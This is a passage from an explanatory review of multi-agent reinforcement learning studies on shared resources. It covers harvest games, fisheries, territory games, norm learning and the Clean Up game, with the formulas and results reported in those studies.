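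The run without tagging supports Wu, because agents that had learned to leave enough apples for regrowth would not have needed the beam. Few people would call it cooperation if fishing crews spared the fish by sinking one another's boats. Perolat and colleagues put "solved" in quotation marks when they say that their agents solved the tragedy of the commons.

Tagging here seems better described as rationing by force than as cooperation. If we defined cooperation by its results, tagging would count as cooperation in this game and as defection in Gathering, although agents do it for the same reason in both. That definition might still satisfy someone who cares only about the apples, since the group does escape the worst outcome without a designer telling it how.

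The recovery also depends on the learning algorithm. Caftory and colleagues reproduced it with deep Q-learning, the method that Perolat and colleagues used, which learns from a store of older experience. They could not reproduce it with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly, in small steps, using only recent experience. The PPO agents overharvested and never recovered, even with prolonged training and different settings. Caftory and colleagues suspect that once the field has collapsed, PPO agents have only collapsed fields to learn from.

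Q-learning doesn't guarantee a recovery either. Wu trained ten independent Q-learners that could tag one another. Their average return peaked near 67 early and then fell to about 50, while their sustainability score dropped from about 480 to 260. Training continued past 5,000 episodes, well beyond the point where Perolat and colleagues' agents had recovered, although the two experiments differ in other ways.

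### Harvest schedules from a meaningless signal

Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, got selfish agents to preserve a stock without any beam. Their agents ran boats in a simulated fishery. At each step, every boat chose an effort between 0 and 1. If the stock is s and the boats' efforts add up to E, the catch H and the next stock s′ are

$$H = \frac{sE}{2S}, \qquad s' = (s-H)\,e^{\,r\left(1-\frac{s-H}{S}\right)}$$

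Here S is the level at which an unfished stock settles and r is its growth rate, which was 1 in most runs. The formula for H holds as long as the catch doesn't exceed the stock and the stock stays below 2S. The boats divide the catch in proportion to their efforts, so the resource is perfectly divisible. They catch more fish for the same effort when the stock is high, so overfishing leads to poor catches long before the fish disappear.

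Danassis and colleagues controlled scarcity with a multiplier M, which they varied from 0.2 to 1.2. Their equations imply that if the boats fish at a constant rate, the stock survives only when their average effort is below M. At M = 0.5, for example, the stock eventually collapses if every boat keeps fishing at more than half effort. When M is above 1, the stock survives even if every boat fishes at full effort, though catches will be poor.

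Each boat observed only its own previous effort and catch, not the stock, the number of other boats or what they were doing. The experimenters then added a counter that every boat could observe and that had no connection with the fish. It cycled through a fixed set of numbers, usually as many as there were boats, and started at a random point in each episode.

In experiments with up to 64 boats, the counter raised the fleet's total reward by 258 per cent on average. Gains ranged from less than 10 per cent where fish were abundant to 3,306 per cent. Part of the improvement came from settings in which fleets without the counter wiped out the stock early and earned almost nothing afterwards. With 32 or 64 boats, only fleets with the counter preserved a stock that full effort would have destroyed.

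In one run with four boats, a four-number counter and M = 0.5, two boats fished on numbers 1 and 3 and the other two on numbers 2 and 4. Without the counter, all four fished at every step, at about 40 per cent effort. Taking turns didn't necessarily reduce the total effort, since two boats at 80 per cent would exert as much as four at 40. The counter had the same effect on larger fleets. With eight boats and a counter, about 61 per cent of the fleet was nearly idle at a typical step and 30 per cent was fishing hard, while without one, 84 per cent fished at a moderate level.

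When boats follow independent policies based only on private experience, they can't coordinate from one step to the next, so sometimes too many fish at once. The counter, like a coin toss between two boats at a mooring, gives them a shared signal to act on, even though its numbers mean nothing. The number of values didn't have to match the number of boats. In a fleet of 32, counters with 16 to 48 values all brought large gains, and the counter with the most values brought the largest.

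The reason the boats took turns at all is less obvious. In the earlier example of a stock that doubles, taking turns only made harvesters wait longer. One difference in the fishery is that rest has value. Danassis and colleagues proved that a single owner with full information would switch between maximum effort and none. Two boats with a three-number counter learned something similar. They took turns fishing on two of the numbers and both rested on the third, which probably gave the stock time to recover.

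The other difference is that the boats have to learn. Patience may not have been their main problem, because they had a discount factor of 0.99, and 64 harvesters in the doubling example would need at least 64/65, or about 0.985. The two models differ too much for this comparison to be more than weak evidence. Each boat in a fleet of 64 has to learn the right effort while the other 63 are learning too. Danassis and colleagues say that coordination gets harder as the fleet grows if every boat fishes at every step. A schedule reduces the number of boats that affect one another at any moment.

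So agents may take turns over a divisible resource because turns are easier to learn than exact quantities. They can also combine the two methods. The four boats divided the fishing time between two pairs, and each pair then divided its catch by quantity.

This is closer to cooperation than the recovery in the harvest game, because nobody forces the idle boats to stay idle. But the result depends on the learning method, which was PPO. When Danassis and colleagues tried another algorithm, they found no sustainable policies in any setting, with or without the counter.

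### Newer methods on open maps

These experiments date from 2017 to 2021. Researchers have since trained agents to leave apples unpicked on open maps, mostly by changing what each agent learns from.

One approach is to give agents a stake in one another's harvest. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) had agents exchange part of their rewards and varied how much each agent valued another's apple relative to its own. On the open map, fully selfish PPO agents had a return of 67, and those that valued another's apple at a quarter of their own had a return of only 70. The return rose to 283 at half value, 393 at three-quarters and 420 at full value. Agents on maps with walls needed less sharing to do well. Guo and colleagues suggest that restraint is harder when space is not divided.

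They also found that a single selfish agent among restrained ones does severe damage on the open map. It takes the last apple in a patch, and the others respond to the shortage by holding back even more. An agent did better by restraining itself if everyone else did, so the motive for defecting was fear of being exploited rather than greed. These tests may understate the temptation to cheat, because the selfish agents had learned among other selfish agents and had not trained specifically to exploit restrained ones.

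Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, tried to make agents cooperative without leaving them open to exploitation. Their method starts from the *advantage* of an action, which measures how much better it turned out than the agent expected. Ordinary PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. With two agents, Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage at step t with

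$$A^{*}_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\right)A^2_t$$

The sum measures how well things have gone for agent 1 so far, A² is the other agent's advantage, and β sets the strength of the extra term. Agent 1 becomes more likely to repeat actions that benefit the other agent if things have gone well, and less likely if they have gone badly. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained this way learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

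Duque and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment on an open harvest map with five copies of the trained agent and two exploiters. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a trained exploiter scores 1, Advantage Alignment scored 1.63 and PPO scored 0.94. The Advantage Alignment agents also kept more of the apple bushes alive for longer. The scores come from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run might do worse.

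PPO agents that learned from everyone's summed rewards scored only 0.39, less than selfish ones. Yet full reward sharing had given the best results on Guo and colleagues' open map. The results probably differ because all of Guo and colleagues' agents shared, whereas Duque and colleagues added two that didn't. Agents that have learned only to be generous keep leaving apples for others to take. Agents harvesting an open stock need to be able to hold back and also to respond to those that won't.

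Both methods use information about other agents' rewards during training. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) did not use this information in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*. Each of their agents learned to predict its own reward from what it saw and did, then used the same predictor to estimate the others' rewards from what they saw and did. An agent that stripped a patch could therefore estimate that it had left the others worse off. The best version earned twice the total return of plain PPO, and its agents ate their apples four times as late in the episode on average.

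Wu gave each agent a reputation based on how other agents judged it under fixed rules: eating one of the last two apples in view was bad, standing next to such an apple and leaving it was good, and tagging an agent in good standing was bad. Agents could also pass their opinions on to others. Wu added each agent's reputation to its reward, and average returns rose from about 50 to more than 110, with less tagging. The agents did show restraint, but Wu's rules had already defined it, and agents learned to follow them because doing so increased their reward.

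Caftory and colleagues ranked whole episodes by a measure of how the group had fared, such as efficiency, and trained a model to predict which episodes ranked higher. They then used the model's predictions, instead of apples eaten, as the agents' reward. One version of the model learned to give a lower reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one surrounded by others, and the PPO agents that had been stuck in collapse escaped it.

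All of these methods give agents more to learn from than the apples they collect themselves. The fishery counter is a much smaller addition, since it doesn't change rewards or give agents any information about the other boats, but Danassis and colleagues did not test it on a harvest map.

Preserving the stock doesn't guarantee equal shares, even though apples are easy to divide. When Wu's agents shared their opinions with the whole population, they collected the most apples but divided them less equally than agents without reputations did, possibly because agents with bad reputations faced repeated time-outs. Mohamed and colleagues got their highest harvest returns by letting agents see one another's true rewards, but one agent got almost all of the extra apples. In contrast, *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) reports high equality in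 the harvest game under every method it compared, including two whose total rewards rose and then collapsed.

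## When agents can keep others out

On an open map, an agent that leaves the last apple in a patch may lose it to another agent. An agent that has the patch to itself has no reason to eat that apple until the episode is nearly over. Exclusion turns part of a shared stock into something like private property, because the agent that holds back also collects the later harvest. This is why private owners needed less patience than harvesters who shared in the earlier example of a doubling stock.

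But a simulated orchard has no deeds or police. Unless the designer builds a fence, an agent has to keep others out itself, which takes time it could spend eating.

### One agent with a beam

Perolat and colleagues tested whether a learning agent would claim a resource for itself by keeping others out. They put twelve agents on the large open harvest map and gave only one of them the tagging beam, so the other eleven could walk and eat but not tag.

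The tagger learned to hold a territory. It roamed over less of the map than the other eleven agents did and collected more apples. The apple stock inside its territory generally stayed healthy, while the other agents stripped most of the rest of the map.

The tagger may have settled for part of the map because keeping every rival out of play would leave little time to collect apples. Each hit removes a rival for 25 steps, so keeping eleven rivals out for a 1,000-step episode would take 440 hits, or somewhat fewer if one shot caught several rivals. To guard a corner, the tagger only has to hit the agents that come near it.

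It's less clear that the tagger learned restraint. Perolat and colleagues designed this map so that one agent alone couldn't strip it of apples, and the tagger's stock may have survived partly because so few agents were eating from it. Their earlier run with a single agent on a small map is better evidence that a sole owner can learn to spare apples. The eleven agents without a beam had to share what was left, and because the experiment compares individuals, it doesn't show whether the group gained from having an owner.

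### Walls and doorways

In a second experiment, all twelve agents could tag, and the maps differed in how easily an agent could guard a region. Three maps had the same number of apples in the same places. On the first, walls enclosed four regions with one entrance each. The second added two entrances to every region, and the third had no interior walls. A fourth map kept the single entrances, but the apples in one region were closer together and so regrew faster.

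Equality was lower where agents could more easily keep others out. Perolat and colleagues also checked whether the same agent kept earning the highest returns. They picked the agent with the highest returns in the first 1,000 episodes and followed it through the rest of training.

| Map | Entrances per region | What happened to the early leader |
|---|---|---|
| Equal regions | 1 | Its advantage faded |
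| Equal regions | 3 | It had no lasting advantage |
| No interior walls | Open on all sides | It had no lasting advantage |
| One richer region | 1 | It stayed ahead |

The first agent to learn how to guard a doorway could take far more than its share. The others eventually caught up on the map with equal regions, probably because the remaining three regions were just as good, but they never did on the map with a richer region. An agent that later learned to guard one of the poorer regions there would still have earned less than the agent guarding the richer one.

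Rich land may also be more tempting to defend. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world of language-model agents, aggression and territorial behaviour were highest when food was plentiful. Leibo and colleagues found the opposite in their apple-gathering game, where scarcity made agents fire more often, though the two worlds and their agents also differ in most other ways.

The three maps with identical apples are a controlled test of excludability. Ease of guarding seems to matter more than how much the walls obstruct movement, because the map with three entrances per region also had walls, and no agent kept an early lead there.

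The apples were equally easy to split on all three maps, so these maps don't test divisibility. An experiment could vary divisibility by keeping the walls and putting the same total reward into fewer, larger apples. The comparison with the richer region is harder to interpret, because that map changed both where the apples were and how fast they regrew.

### When everyone has a beam

The lone tagger had an easy time because nobody could tag it back. Perolat and colleagues plotted the results of the test that mixed taggers and non-taggers in different proportions as a *Schelling diagram*, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. One line shows a tagger's average return and the other shows a non-tagger's, both plotted against the number of agents that don't tag. If one line is higher everywhere, an agent does better with that policy whatever the others do.

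Late in training, an agent did better by tagging than by not tagging, no matter how many others tagged. The only equilibrium was therefore for all twelve agents to tag, even though the group did best when seven of them did not.

The diagram also shows that once more than five agents have stopped tagging, each further agent that stops raises the returns of the remaining taggers and lowers those of the other non-taggers. Returns are unequal even in the group's best outcome. This looks like a milder version of the case with a lone tagger, with a few taggers doing well while the non-taggers crowd together.

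Excluding others can preserve the stock of apples but still reduce how many the group collects. Five taggers may be enough to limit harvesting, and the other seven waste time if they start aiming at one another too.

### Rooms that need one guard or two

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) turned these situations into standard tests. Melting Pot is a collection of more than 50 simulated worlds. Researchers train a group of agents in one of them, then mix the group with unfamiliar agents and measure the trained agents' average return.

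Three of the worlds are versions of the harvest game with different walls. Commons Harvest: Open has no walls, so preserving a patch requires everyone to hold back. In Commons Harvest: Closed, the apples grow in rooms that a single agent can defend. In Commons Harvest: Partnership, each room has two entrances, so it takes two agents to defend. Guo and colleagues gave the closed and partnership maps two rooms each when they rebuilt the games.

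When two agents form a partnership, their room is close to private property with respect to outsiders, but it's a common-pool resource for the two of them. Each has to trust the other to guard its door and to leave enough apples for regrowth. Based on the doubling-stock example, a partnership should be harder to sustain than sole ownership but easier than sharing with many agents.

Agapiou and colleagues trained three standard learning algorithms on every world for a billion steps. They also trained "prosocial" versions, whose agents learned from the group's average reward instead of their own. The selfish agents did better on average. The exceptions they list, where prosocial agents performed best, include Open and Partnership but not Closed. This pattern would make sense if caring about others matters most where an agent can't secure its apples alone, and it fits Guo and colleagues' finding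 that agents on walled maps needed less reward sharing. But Agapiou and colleagues ran each algorithm only three times without careful tuning, and they describe the scores as a rough guide.

Some tests were too hard for any of these methods. In one version of Closed, the trained group meets visitors that tag readily and harvest sustainably. Even agents trained directly on that test did no better than agents acting at random.

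Guarding a room keeps most of the agents out. Agapiou and colleagues note that agents could instead take turns harvesting it, which could produce just as many apples with less inequality. They had never seen agents learn to do this. The agent inside would have to leave a room it could defend and trust the next agent not to overharvest the apples and to leave in turn. Their scoring wouldn't reward taking turns anyway, because it measures the average return and ignores how agents divide it.

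### Painting walls

In Melting Pot's Territory games, agents can exclude each other from a resource that use does not deplete. They claim walls by painting them in their own colour. If nobody repaints a wall for 25 steps, the paint dries and the wall starts to give its owner reward, on average once every 100 steps, for as long as the owner holds it.

Fighting does much more damage here than in the harvest game. Two hits from a beam destroy a wall for good. Two hits on an agent remove it for the rest of the episode, and all its walls become unclaimed. Each wall has only one owner at a time, but there are many walls, so agents can divide them by location.

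How obvious the division is depends on the map:

- In Territory: Rooms, nine agents start in separate rooms, which suggests that each should keep its own. An agent can break through a wall and invade, but it destroys part of the prize and leaves its own room unguarded, which may tempt other neighbours to invade too.
- In Territory: Open, nine agents start close together, at some distance from the walls, and some areas have more walls than others.
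- In Territory: Inside Out, five agents start around the edge of a maze and work inwards. The maze changes every episode, so they have to settle new borders each time.

In Inside Out, a newcomer among four aggressive agents did no better than a random agent, even after training on that exact test. More surprisingly, in a version of Rooms where the other eight agents stood idle and the whole map was free to claim, some of the trained agents, though not most, scored lower than a random one. They may have learned to stay in their own rooms without learning that unclaimed walls elsewhere were valuable.

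### Crops that anyone can eat

Exclusion also affects whether agents will work to improve a resource. In *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents*, Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues (2026) built a world with a nutritious crop that grows poorly unless agents water it, spread its seeds and weed around it. A wild plant grows without help but gives less reward. They describe the crop as a common-pool resource because no agent can exclude the others from it.

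Small groups learned to farm when wild food was scarce and the agents had a high discount factor. In groups of more than about five, agents that ate the crop without tending it became so common that the group never learned to farm. The limit on group size rose to about ten when agents began each episode where they had finished the last one, possibly because each agent then stayed in roughly the same area.

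Farming also survived without fences in populations of up to 32 when agents with high returns could leave copies of themselves, even though free riders with high returns could do so too.

### Ownership without guards

Agents would not need to guard a resource if others respected their claim to it anyway. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, studied agents that infer rules for respecting claims by watching others. Their world has apples, a river that needs cleaning, and coloured areas that mark each agent's territory. The colours have no physical effect, so any agent can walk in and take the apples. But the experienced agents follow a rule against stepping onto a cell that holds an apple in someone else's territory.

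A newcomer begins with a list of 68 possible rules and gives each a probability of 5 per cent. It assumes that everyone else knows the rules and follows them while collecting as much reward as possible. After seeing the others take actions a in situation s, it updates its belief in each rule ν:

$$P_{\text{new}}(\nu) \propto \pi(a \mid s, \nu)\,P_{\text{old}}(\nu)$$

Here π(a | s, ν) is the probability of those actions if ν were the only rule. Suppose an agent walks past a nearby apple in its neighbour's territory to reach one further away. This detour makes little sense if the agent only wants apples, so it is evidence for a property rule. If each such detour were three times as likely with the rule as without it, six of them would raise the newcomer's belief in the rule from 5 per cent to above the 95 per cent threshold at which it starts to obey.

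In the main experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents follow five rules, one of them the property rule. After 300 steps it had learned 83 per cent of these rules on average, whereas methods that learn norms from punishment had needed millions of steps. But only about a third of the rules it had accepted were among the five. For example, the experienced agents kept the river fairly clean, so the newcomer never saw anyone move while the river was very dirty and concluded that moving was forbidden at such times.

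Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave their agents a motive to obey. An agent that accepts the property rule receives a penalty of 1 for breaking it, which cancels the reward for an apple, so it gains nothing by stealing. The experiment therefore shows that agents can learn a property rule, but not that selfish agents would have a reason to follow it. In the contests that Maynard Smith and Parker modelled, animals had such a reason, because a latecomer that challenged an owner risked injury.

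Property rules also arose when no experienced agents were present. Three newcomers watched one another and tried out rules they were unsure of, and the others took this behaviour as evidence for those rules. Two rules against entering other agents' property were among the ten that emerged most often. The published table gives their frequency as 0.31%, but the correct figure is almost certainly 31%, or four runs out of 13, because every entry in the table matches a whole number of runs out of 13. A rule against moving while facing east emerged in six runs. This kind of learning does not favour ownership over a useless rule that agents happen to follow.

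*NormGym* (2026) tests whether agents can learn unfamiliar rules of this kind. A newcomer joins a grid-world community and has to work out a hidden rule from its interactions. Of the 50 rules, 12 restrict where an agent may go and 11 determine who gets a contested resource. The rules are deliberately unlike familiar customs, so that a model is less likely to succeed by recalling its training data.

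### Defence, respect and monopoly

When agents keep to separate areas, it may be hard to tell whether they are defending territory or respecting ownership. In a defended territory, others stay out because the holder drives them away. If they respected the holder's ownership, they would stay out even if it stopped guarding the area. The peace score doesn't distinguish the two, because rivals that have learned to expect the beam may never come close enough for anyone to fire it.

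Monopoly depends on how much one agent gets, and either force or habit can maintain it. Suppose twelve agents live on a map with four equally productive rooms. If three agents share each room equally, the equality score is 1. If each room has a single owner and the other eight agents get nothing, the score is 1/3. If one agent takes everything, it is 1/12. The first two cases both divide the map by room, but the second leaves most agents without a room.

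By this standard, the lone tagger had a defended territory but not a monopoly, because the other eleven agents still harvested the rest of the map. The early leader on the map with a richer region came closer, taking a large share but not everything.

An experimenter could separate defence from respect by disabling the beam and continuing training. Rivals that had stayed away only to avoid the beam should eventually move in. One test in Territory: Rooms comes close to this by replacing one of the nine agents with one that does nothing, so its neighbours can take its room unopposed. But the idle agent never paints its walls either, so a neighbour that moved in might still respect a room that another agent had claimed. In a better test, the owner would paint its walls, wait for the paint to dry, and then stop defending them.

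## Sharing the work of maintaining a resource

Unlike an agent that guards a room full of apples, an agent that cleans a shared river doesn't keep most of the benefit of its work. A group that depends on the river has to divide both the harvest and the work of maintaining the river.

### The Clean Up game

Researchers often study this problem in a game called Clean Up, which Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. The map has an orchard on one side and a river on the other. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in the river. Agents can remove waste with a cleaning beam, but its range is too short for them to clean the river while eating apples in the orchard.

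Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, set the chance that an apple regrows at each step to

$$p = 0.03 \times \frac{0.32 - F}{0.32}$$

for their learning agents, where F is the share of the river covered in waste. A clean river gives a chance of 0.03, a river with 16 per cent waste gives half of that, and at 32 per cent nothing grows. Training episodes began with a fully polluted river and an empty orchard, so nobody could eat until somebody cleaned.

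A group can divide the cleaning by quantity, place or time, just as it can divide a harvest. Each agent could clear a fixed amount of waste, look after its own stretch of river or work a shift. The group could also leave the job to specialists. Very small shares are wasteful because each visit to the river requires a walk there and back. Leibo, Dueñez-Guzman and colleagues (2021) note in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* that a single agent can't clean well enough to keep apples growing quickly.

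Hughes, Zhu and colleagues also had people play Clean Up in groups of five. They counted anyone who cleaned for at least 76 steps in an episode as a cleaner, then compared how many apples people ate on average:

| Situation | Apples per person |
|---|---|
| Free rider, when the other four clean | 466 |
| Cleaner, when all five clean | 372 |
| Cleaner, when nobody else cleans | 150 |
| Free rider, when nobody cleans | 110 |

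A free rider among cleaners does best, so the motive to defect is greed. Fear is not a motive, because a lone cleaner eats more than anyone in a group without cleaners. People chose whether to clean, so some of these differences may reflect skill. But Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, found the same pattern in a variant of the game when they instructed language models to act selfishly or for the group.

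These payoffs resemble the game of chicken. Each agent would rather someone else did the cleaning, but if nobody else will, it is better off cleaning than leaving the work undone. As with the mooring when collisions are damaging, more than one arrangement can be stable. The same agents might always clean, or the agents might take turns.

### Discomfort at being ahead or behind

Agents that cared only about their own apples failed to cooperate in Clean Up. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues gave theirs a dislike of inequality, using a formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. In a group of N agents, agent i learns from the reward

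$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_j - e_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_i - e_j,\,0)$$

Here r is the agent's reward at that step, and e is a running total of recent rewards in which older ones count for progressively less. The running total is necessary because agents eat at different times, so comparing single steps would count every apple eaten as an inequality. The weights α and β set the penalties for having a lower or higher total than others, which are crude forms of envy and guilt respectively.

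The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose one agent in a group of five has a recent total of 3 and the others have 1 each. If the leading agent has the guilt penalty, it loses 0.05/4 × 8 = 0.1 at that step. If one of the others has the envy penalty, it loses 5/4 × 2 = 2.5.

Guilt helped agents cooperate in Clean Up. Groups of five guilty agents reached a high total return, with two of the five consistently doing a lot of cleaning. An agent that is ahead can easily reduce the gap by cleaning, because that produces apples for the others. An agent that stays in the orchard also feels guilt soon after eating, long before waste stops the apples from growing. When the experimenters delayed the guilt signal, the benefit disappeared.

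Guilt works only if a large part of the group feels it. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues explain this with a simple model of a large group in which x of the N agents clean. In the short run, a free rider earns d and a cleaner earns less, c. The free rider is then ahead of the group's average by (d − c)x/N. If it loses w for every unit by which it is ahead, cleaning is the better choice when

$$w\,(d-c)\,\frac{x}{N} > d-c, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \frac{x}{N} > \frac{1}{w}.$$

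At w = 2, more than half of the group must already be cleaning. When hardly anyone cleans, a free rider isn't ahead of anyone, so it has little to feel guilty about.

Envy didn't help in Clean Up. Agents can fine each other with a second beam, which takes 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's, but a fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive to free riders. In the harvest game, where agents only have to leave apples alone to cooperate, envy helped much more than guilt. Envious agents fined others at the moment they overate, which taught the others to hold back. One envious agent in a group of five was enough to sustain the harvest, although the fines wasted a lot of the group's reward.

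The two cleaners in the guilty groups divided the duty by role, which is a fragile solution. Leibo, Dueñez-Guzman and colleagues warn that a group that relies on particular members to clean will probably do badly when those members are absent. Rotation also has a weakness. In one of their tests, the trained agents meet visitors that clean only while at least two others are cleaning. If the trained agents leave a gap between shifts, the visitors stop, and two agents have to go back to the river to restart them.

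### Spreading the work and the apples

Later methods were designed to keep the work from falling to a few agents. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, a paper written for a 2022 conference, trained pairs of agents to value each other's future rewards and to prefer equal ones. In a version of Clean Up where the cleaning beam failed half the time, both agents ended up cleaning in nine of ten training runs. With the older dislike of inequality, both ended up cleaning in two of ten. When each agent learned from its own reward, or from the pair's average, one agent cleaned and the other free-rode in every run.

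Sharing the work also made it more productive. The pairs that learned from the average reward cleaned almost as often as the fair-minded pairs but earned 42 per cent less. The paper doesn't establish why, but perhaps one agent couldn't pick apples as fast as the other's cleaning made them grow.

Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, scaled this idea up to seven agents. Each agent maximises

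$$J_i = \log V_i + \alpha \sum_{j \neq i} \log V_j$$

where V is an agent's expected discounted reward and α is the weight it puts on the others. The logarithm favours whoever has least. A small gain for an agent that expects 2 apples counts ten times as much as the same gain for an agent that expects 20.

With α = 1, groups collected about 120 apples per episode in fairly equal shares. Groups that maximised their plain total collected only about 40. Just two agents in these groups harvested, while some cleaned and others did nothing useful. Xu and colleagues attribute the smaller harvest to each agent being rewarded for apples it had nothing to do with, which makes it hard for the agent to learn which of its own actions helped. When they varied α, the harvest was largest at 0.7.

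Apples grew quickly in these tests, so seven agents put little pressure on the orchard. Xu and colleagues also measured how evenly the agents ate, but this doesn't show how they divided the cleaning. The agents could eat equally whether they took turns cleaning, kept to separate stretches of river, or cleaned whenever they happened to be nearby.

### Cleaning in view of others

Hughes, Zhu and colleagues studied how groups of people and groups of learning agents divide the cleaning. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) had already reported the same experiment in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*.

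The 120 participants played in 24 groups of five and earned half a penny per point. Each group played seven episodes of about two minutes in each of two conditions, and half of the groups played the anonymous condition first. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike, and participants saw only their own bar.

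The experimenters trained 120 agents for each condition, each with its own neural network, and tested them in 24 groups of five. To the reward for apples they added a reward for reputation:

$$r_{\text{reputation}} = -\alpha\max(\bar{c} - c_{\text{self}},\,0) - \beta\max(c_{\text{self}} - \bar{c},\,0)$$

Here $c_{\text{self}}$ is the agent's own contribution score and $\bar{c}$ is the group's average. Each step of cleaning adds 1 to the score, which otherwise shrinks by 3 per cent per step, so a contribution's effect on the score halves in about 23 steps. The weights varied between agents, with α from 2.4 to 3.0 and β from 0.16 to 0.20. The penalty for falling below the average is therefore about 15 times the penalty for rising above it by the same amount.

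The formula has the same form as the one for inequality, but it compares work instead of apples. It never adds a positive reward, so agents still have to eat to do well. In the anonymous condition, the agents received very noisy contribution scores.

| Average per group | People, anonymous | People, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | Agents, identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total return | 982 | 1,227 | 339 | 604 |
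| Steps spent cleaning | 337 | 396 | 299 | 422 |
| Turn-taking | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Territoriality | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

When players were identifiable, people cleaned 18 per cent more and earned 25 per cent more, while agents cleaned 41 per cent more and earned 78 per cent more. All of these differences between conditions are statistically significant. The returns of people and agents aren't directly comparable, because people played longer episodes in which apples and waste appeared at different rates.

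Hughes, Zhu and colleagues argue that earlier explanations of cooperation in Clean Up, such as inequity aversion or contracts between agents, don't predict any effect of anonymity because they don't depend on the agents' identities. This supports the reputation model, but less strongly than it appears to, because the agents had a motive to match the group's contributions and the anonymous condition scrambled the numbers they needed to do so.

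The human result is more surprising, but the experiment changed two things at once. Identifiable players could both recognise one another and see everyone's contributions. Bars showing contributions without names might also have worked, by letting people see that they were cleaning less than the rest. However, participants said they worried more about what others thought of their cleaning when they were identifiable (an average of 4.0 on a seven-point scale) than when they were anonymous (1.8).

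### How much rotation there was

The turn-taking score is based on the order in which players enter the river to clean. Each turn scores 0.25 for every turn others have taken since the same player's previous turn, up to a maximum of 1. The group's score is the average across turns. It is 0 if one player does all the cleaning and 1 if all five rotate strictly.

If every turn went to one of the five players at random, the chance that exactly k turns by others separate two turns by the same player would be 0.2 × 0.8^k, and the expected score would be 0.59. The human groups scored 0.58 and 0.62, very close to this random baseline. The identifiable agents scored 0.75, which is well above the baseline and matches what four agents would score by rotating strictly while the fifth never cleaned.

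The agents rotated, but the evidence that people did is weak. The score depends on both the order of turns and the number of players who take part. Three players who rotate strictly score only 0.5, less than five who clean in random order. Some human groups may have taken turns more regularly than their scores suggest, if one or two members rarely cleaned. But the small rise in the score under identifiability could equally mean that more people cleaned, without taking turns more regularly.

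Among both people and agents, groups that took turns more also earned more. In a statistical analysis, turn-taking accounted for part of the extra return that came with identifiability: 29 per cent for people and 47 per cent for agents. The experimenters didn't assign groups to take turns, though, so some other difference between the groups could explain part of the link.

The territoriality score measures how little the players' paths through the river overlap. When all five enter the river, it equals 1 divided by the average number of different players who visit each square. A score of 1 means no two players share a square, and 0.2 means all five visit every square. The agents' score fell from 0.58 to 0.42, which corresponds roughly to a rise from 1.7 to 2.4 visitors per square.

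Some of that fall may occur because players who clean more also walk around the river more, so their paths cross more often even if they divide the work as before. The level in each condition is therefore better evidence than the change between conditions. In both conditions, people and agents alike shared much of the river rather than keeping to clearly separate stretches.

### Whether turns are easier to learn

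Hughes, Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents take turns cleaning because turn-taking is easier to discover than dividing the river into territories. When a cleaner walks back to the orchard to eat, the river soon fills with waste and apples become scarce unless another agent goes to clean. An agent in the orchard can therefore learn to treat a returning cleaner as a cue to go. There is no similar cue for keeping to a territory. Agents begin by moving at random, and five of them are very unlikely to stay in five separate stretches of river long enough to discover that the arrangement works.

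This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately from the other features of their model, and the anonymous condition gives a reason to doubt it. Agents in that condition could still see a cleaner leave the river without recognising it, so they had the same cue. They scored 0.56 for turn-taking, slightly below the random baseline. The cue may help agents organise their turns once they want to share the work, but it didn't produce rotation by itself.

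The reputation reward probably explains much of the sharing. If an agent stays in the orchard while others clean, its score soon falls below the average, and it is penalised until it cleans again or the others' scores fade. This discourages permanent specialisation like that of the two cleaners in the guilty groups. But it doesn't favour taking turns over cleaning separate territories, because an agent's score rises equally wherever it cleans.

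The agents may have failed to divide the river because partial territories brought no extra reward, and not only because random movement rarely produces territories. The lone tagger in the harvest game did learn a territory by trial and error, but it got to eat the apples it kept from others, so even a partly defended territory rewarded it. A cleaner gains nothing extra from having its own stretch of river, since the whole group shares the benefit wherever the waste is removed.

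An experimenter could start agents in separate stretches of river and then let them keep learning. If they stayed there, the better explanation for turn-taking would be that territories are hard to discover, but if they gradually went back to taking turns, the better explanation would be their incentives.

Another way to avoid relying on random exploration is to have a language model write the agents' behaviour as a program. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had two language models write programs for groups of ten agents and revise them based on the results. The average reward alone doesn't show whether too few or too many agents are cleaning, since both reduce it. Gallego therefore added the group measures described earlier to the feedback. Too few cleaners lead to low sustainability, and too many lead to low equality, because cleaners lose reward when they use their beams. With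 this feedback, the better model's groups earned 54 per cent more in Clean Up.

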